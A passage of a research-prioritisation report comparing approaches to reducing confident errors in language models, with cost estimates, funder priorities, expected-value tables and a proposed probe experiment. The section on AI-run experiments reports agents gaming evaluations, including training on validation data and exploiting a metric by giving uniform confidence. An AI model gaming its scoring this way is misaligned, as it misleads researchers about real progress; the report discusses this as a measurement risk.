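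| Tests in agent work and with human readers | Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step cut the share of questions where people clicked a link from 56% to 32% | 60% (40–80) | 40% (20–60) | 70% (50–85) | 1 (0.3–2) | One small trial misleads developers about other users |

### What the methods cost

Training a model costs money once, while a check at the time of use adds to the cost of every answer. Lin and colleagues estimate that stated confidence and probes cost about as much as one ordinary answer, and that k samples cost k times as much. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) gives a typical overhead of 10 to 20 times for consistency-based methods. Semantic entropy also needs a model to compare the meanings of the answers in pairs, and ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons.

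Suppose a service gives a million answers a day at 1 cent each. Drawing two samples per answer instead of one would add $10,000 a day, and drawing ten would add $90,000. Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a check should cost no more than producing the answer. A second sample just meets that limit. A probe meets it easily and had the lowest running cost of the methods they tested. A service could also save money by drawing the second sample only when a program is about to act on the answer.

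Training costs little for small models. Wang and colleagues used 283 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model with CalibSFT, the fine-tuning stage that widens the range of confidence a model states, and the reinforcement learning that followed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an Nvidia H100 processor at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, the whole run would cost about $700 on similar hardware. A model that uses 100 times as many parameters per token would need roughly 100 times the computing, or about $70,000 for each version tested. For small models, labour costs far more than computing. *TasteVal* values an expert's time at $119 an hour, so a month of one researcher's work costs about $19,000.

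Agent tests are expensive because each result takes a long run. An AI-led run in TasteVal cost $282 on average for the best model. Detecting a fall in the confident-error rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 confident results from each system, which would cost roughly $120,000 per system at that price. Trials with readers are cheaper. Paying 3,000 people $5 each would cost $15,000, before staff time.

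### How crowded each direction is

Research on uncertainty in language models is active, but less of it concerns confident errors than paper titles suggest. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) searched papers published since 2020 by the Association for Computational Linguistics and found 600 with words such as "uncertainty", "confidence" or "calibration" in the title. It kept only 67 after excluding irrelevant papers, papers that dealt only with classification and papers with very unusual evaluations.

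Probes, which read uncertainty from a model's activations, are less neglected than their supporters say. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) sort methods by where in the model's computation they read uncertainty. They call work on activations under-explored, but their tables have 41 entries for it, not far below the 48 for token probabilities. Methods that compare meanings or use stated confidence have 53 entries. A few methods are counted more than once.

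The same tables suggest that researchers neglect decisions much more than signals. Only 17 of the 142 entries report a metric that Liang and colleagues class as measuring decisions, while most report a ranking measure such as AUROC. This is the main reason tests with readers and agents get the highest additional share, at 70%.

That share may fall soon. In the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues classified, work on agents was nearly absent before 2024 and grew quickly into 2026. The most common combination, with 18 papers, was sampling in systems that retrieve documents, where marked answers are often available. Neither the 120 papers nor the background works they collected tested whether probes trained on factual questions can predict whether an agent's actions are correct, though a separate search found a probe that stops agents' runs early when they are likely to fail.

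Fewer researchers do causal work. Liu and colleagues describe research on models' self-assessment as sparse and fragmented, without agreement even on definitions. The additional share of 60% for causal work is also based on a judgement that companies have little commercial reason to explain a model's confidence if they can rescale it.

### What funders ask for

Three large funders of AI safety research cover parts of this field, but they describe it in different terms.

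Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) comes closest to the six directions. Its research questions include how models represent uncertainty internally, which fits causal study, and how to build evaluations that stay valid when developers optimise for them, which fits benchmarks. Its aims also include interventions that still work in new situations and ways to communicate uncertainty about safety so that people can make good decisions.

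In *Probabilistic Methods*, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project invites work on systems that track and communicate their uncertainty, on benchmarks for honesty, and on estimating the chance of failures too rare to find by random sampling. Confident errors in a very accurate model are rare in this way. If one answer in 1,000 is a confident error, a developer must mark about 10,000 answers to find ten. The methods the institute describes need a formal definition of both the questions and the failure, but most factual questions have neither.

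The institute also wants alternatives to the kind of reinforcement learning that settles on the single highest-rewarded answer. One candidate, the GFlowNet, produces each answer with probability proportional to its reward. This could preserve the variation that sampling checks rely on, but the institute notes that researchers can't yet efficiently measure how well a GFlowNet has learned these probabilities.

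Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was less receptive. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its call for proposals, listed 21 areas of technical research. One area the funder favoured covered models that break their developers' rules, but only when they competently pursue a bad goal. That area excluded cases where models "merely hallucinate" or make mistakes, because the funder expected such failures to fade as models became more capable.

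Leading models now give far fewer wrong answers, which also removes many confident errors. But on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, there is little evidence that stronger models state lower confidence than weaker ones. Funders who want to reduce the remaining errors therefore can't rely on improvements in capability alone.

### Whether developers would use the results

Outsiders can't easily tell which developers train for calibration or abstention. Anthropic publishes a net score for its models, right answers minus wrong ones, so it at least tracks the trade-off. OpenAI researchers helped write the paper that proposed stating penalties in test questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also declined far more questions on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini, probably because of its training. Google DeepMind and Apple have published research on how confidence arises. None of this is a public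 statement that a company rewards models for stating their confidence accurately.

Reward training is the direction most likely to be adopted, with an estimated 50% chance, because it fits into developers' existing training and adds little to the cost of each answer. It would lose this advantage if it made models less accurate. Developers would not release a model like the small search agent whose accuracy on one set of questions was nearly halved by RLCR.

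Reforming benchmarks requires changing only a few influential leaderboards. AA-Omniscience already subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so penalizing errors is commercially acceptable, but developers may resist a 9-point penalty that would give their best models negative scores.

Sampling has a lower adoption figure than probes because it requires extra computation for every answer, even though it doesn't need access to the model's weights. The obstacle for tests with readers is that developers have to act on results they may not welcome, such as a finding that a popular display makes people check answers less.

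### Where gains may fail to carry over

Sampling is the most likely to transfer because it needs no training data and has worked on 17 tasks. Its main weakness is missing errors that a model repeats across samples.

The 40% for reward training reflects three doubts. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, confidence training on unfamiliar subjects mostly teaches a model to report its own consistency, and agents may behave differently. In Lin and colleagues' agent experiments, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

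Probes face similar doubts about new subjects, and they may stop working if developers reward models for good probe scores.

For causal work, the 15% refers to corrections. The understanding gained from this work may transfer better, since Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found the same overall pattern of stored confidence in models from three developers. But corrections so far have mostly lowered confidence for all answers, which rescaling does more easily.

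A benchmark transfers to ordinary use if models that score better on it also make fewer confident errors there. Comparing models at equal accuracy and reporting how many questions each one answered both make this more likely. Even then, a developer could teach a model when to abstain on short trivia questions but leave it overconfident about tax rules.

### What AI-run experiments favour

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments well when a program can score the results quickly. In TasteVal, a model proposes experiments on eight AI research tasks and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time each model needs with that of the best human attempt at the same task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much ($282 against $9,123).

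They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. For four tasks, they also made versions that hid the scoring function. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

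If the drop is real, it favours reward training, sampling and probes, because a program with an answer key and a Brier score can grade a new reward or probe in minutes. A trial with readers takes weeks, and no single score shows whether a causal explanation is right. Judgments of research ideas are also hard to score. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels only 77% of the time.

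Cheaper experiments don't necessarily make a research direction a better investment. Suppose AI agents halve the cost of research on probes, but other groups use the same agents, so the share of funded work that wouldn't have happened anyway also halves. The value per dollar then stays the same. Anyone can rent these agents, so that share could easily fall as much as the cost does. A funder might do better to pay for work that agents can't easily score.

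Automatic scoring also makes good benchmarks more valuable, because an agent will exploit a bad one. An agent scored only on ECE can succeed by giving every answer the same confidence. In TasteVal, a third of the submissions that broke the rules had trained on the validation data. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. Chance can easily produce differences of one or two points of AUROC, which are common in this field.

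The agents may also be poor at finding new kinds of signal. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined known parts. That is enough to improve a reward or choose a probe's layer, but fixing repeated errors may require a new idea.

### How the order changes

The expected value of each direction combines these judgements with one more, the share of confident errors that a working method would stop people or programs from acting on. For benchmarks this share is 20%, so the expected value is 20% × 60% × 40% × 40% = 1.9% of confident errors for $1 million. The table gives the expected value of each direction, first using these judgements and then under three pessimistic assumptions.

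| Direction | Errors prevented if it works | Value per $1 million | Training gains don't transfer | Developers ignore new benchmarks | Probes fail on consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with agents and readers | 15% (5–30) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Benchmarks | 20% (10–40) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Probes | 25% (10–40) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling and cross-model checks | 15% (5–25) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
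| Reward training | 30% (15–50) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Causal study and correction | 30% (5–60) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If training gains don't transfer, reward training drops to last place because its chance of transfer falls from 40% to 5%. Benchmarks drop from second to fourth. They work mainly by changing how developers train models, so their chance of transfer also falls, from 60% to 30%.

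If developers ignore new benchmarks, their chance of adoption falls from 40% to 5%, which puts benchmarks last. The adoption figures for training and for trials with readers also fall by half, because developers who don't care about the score have less reason to train for it or to act on the trials. Tests, probes and sampling then rank about equally.

The last assumption is that activations don't reveal errors that a model repeats every time. Probes would then prevent 5% of the errors instead of 25% and fall from third place to fifth. Causal correction would fall from 30% to 10%, reward training from 30% to 20%, and benchmarks from 20% to 15%, since a model can't learn to report doubt that its activations don't contain. The value for sampling wouldn't change, because it already allows for the fact that sampling can't detect repeated errors.

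Tests with agents and readers stay first in all three cases, but benchmarks would overtake them if other groups would run nearly half of these tests anyway. That is plausible because research on agents is growing rapidly.

These values are all imprecise. If the errors in the five judgements are independent, their ranges imply that the true value for benchmarks could easily be four times the estimate or a quarter of it. Probes, sampling and reward training are therefore too close to rank, and even the sixfold gap between the top and bottom of the list is modest compared with the uncertainty.

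### The cheapest experiment that would change the order

The value of probes depends on whether a model's activations reveal errors that it gives every time it is asked the same question. A small experiment can address this, so the assessment of probes could change the most for the least money.

Evidence conflicts on whether a model's activations help detect confident errors. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered correctly. Compared with classifiers that used only the meanings of 20 sampled answers, those that also used token probabilities and activations had an AUROC 0.001 to 0.043 higher. For one Qwen model on open-ended questions, activations helped most on confident errors, even though every signal became weaker as the model's confidence rose. But the probe that Xi and colleagues trained couldn't identify errors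 that a model kept repeating.

A direct test would work as follows:

1. Ask an open model with about 8 billion parameters questions on several subjects, ten times each, and keep only the questions where all ten answers agree.
2. Train a probe to separate right from wrong answers on some of the subjects.
3. Test it on the unanimous answers in the remaining subjects. Compare it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that reads only the words of the question.

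With 200 wrong and 1,000 right answers in the test, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Computing should cost at most a few hundred dollars, since generating ten answers to every CalibSFT training question would take about 32 GPU-hours, or $80. A month of one researcher's time brings the total to around $20,000.

An AUROC of about 0.7 that clearly beat both comparisons would justify raising the probes' chance of transfer to 70% and the errors they prevent to 35% (again, both are judgements). This would raise their value from 1.2 to 2.9 and rank them first. An AUROC near 0.5 would lower their value to 0.2. If those are the only two outcomes, the current value of 1.2 implies about a 35% chance of the higher AUROC.

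Without the experiment, a funder with $1 million would choose tests with agents and readers, worth 2.5. The $20,000 experiment adds 0.35 × (2.9 − 2.5), or about 0.14, while spending the same amount on tests would add about 0.05. The experiment is therefore worth running even if the funder expects it to fail.
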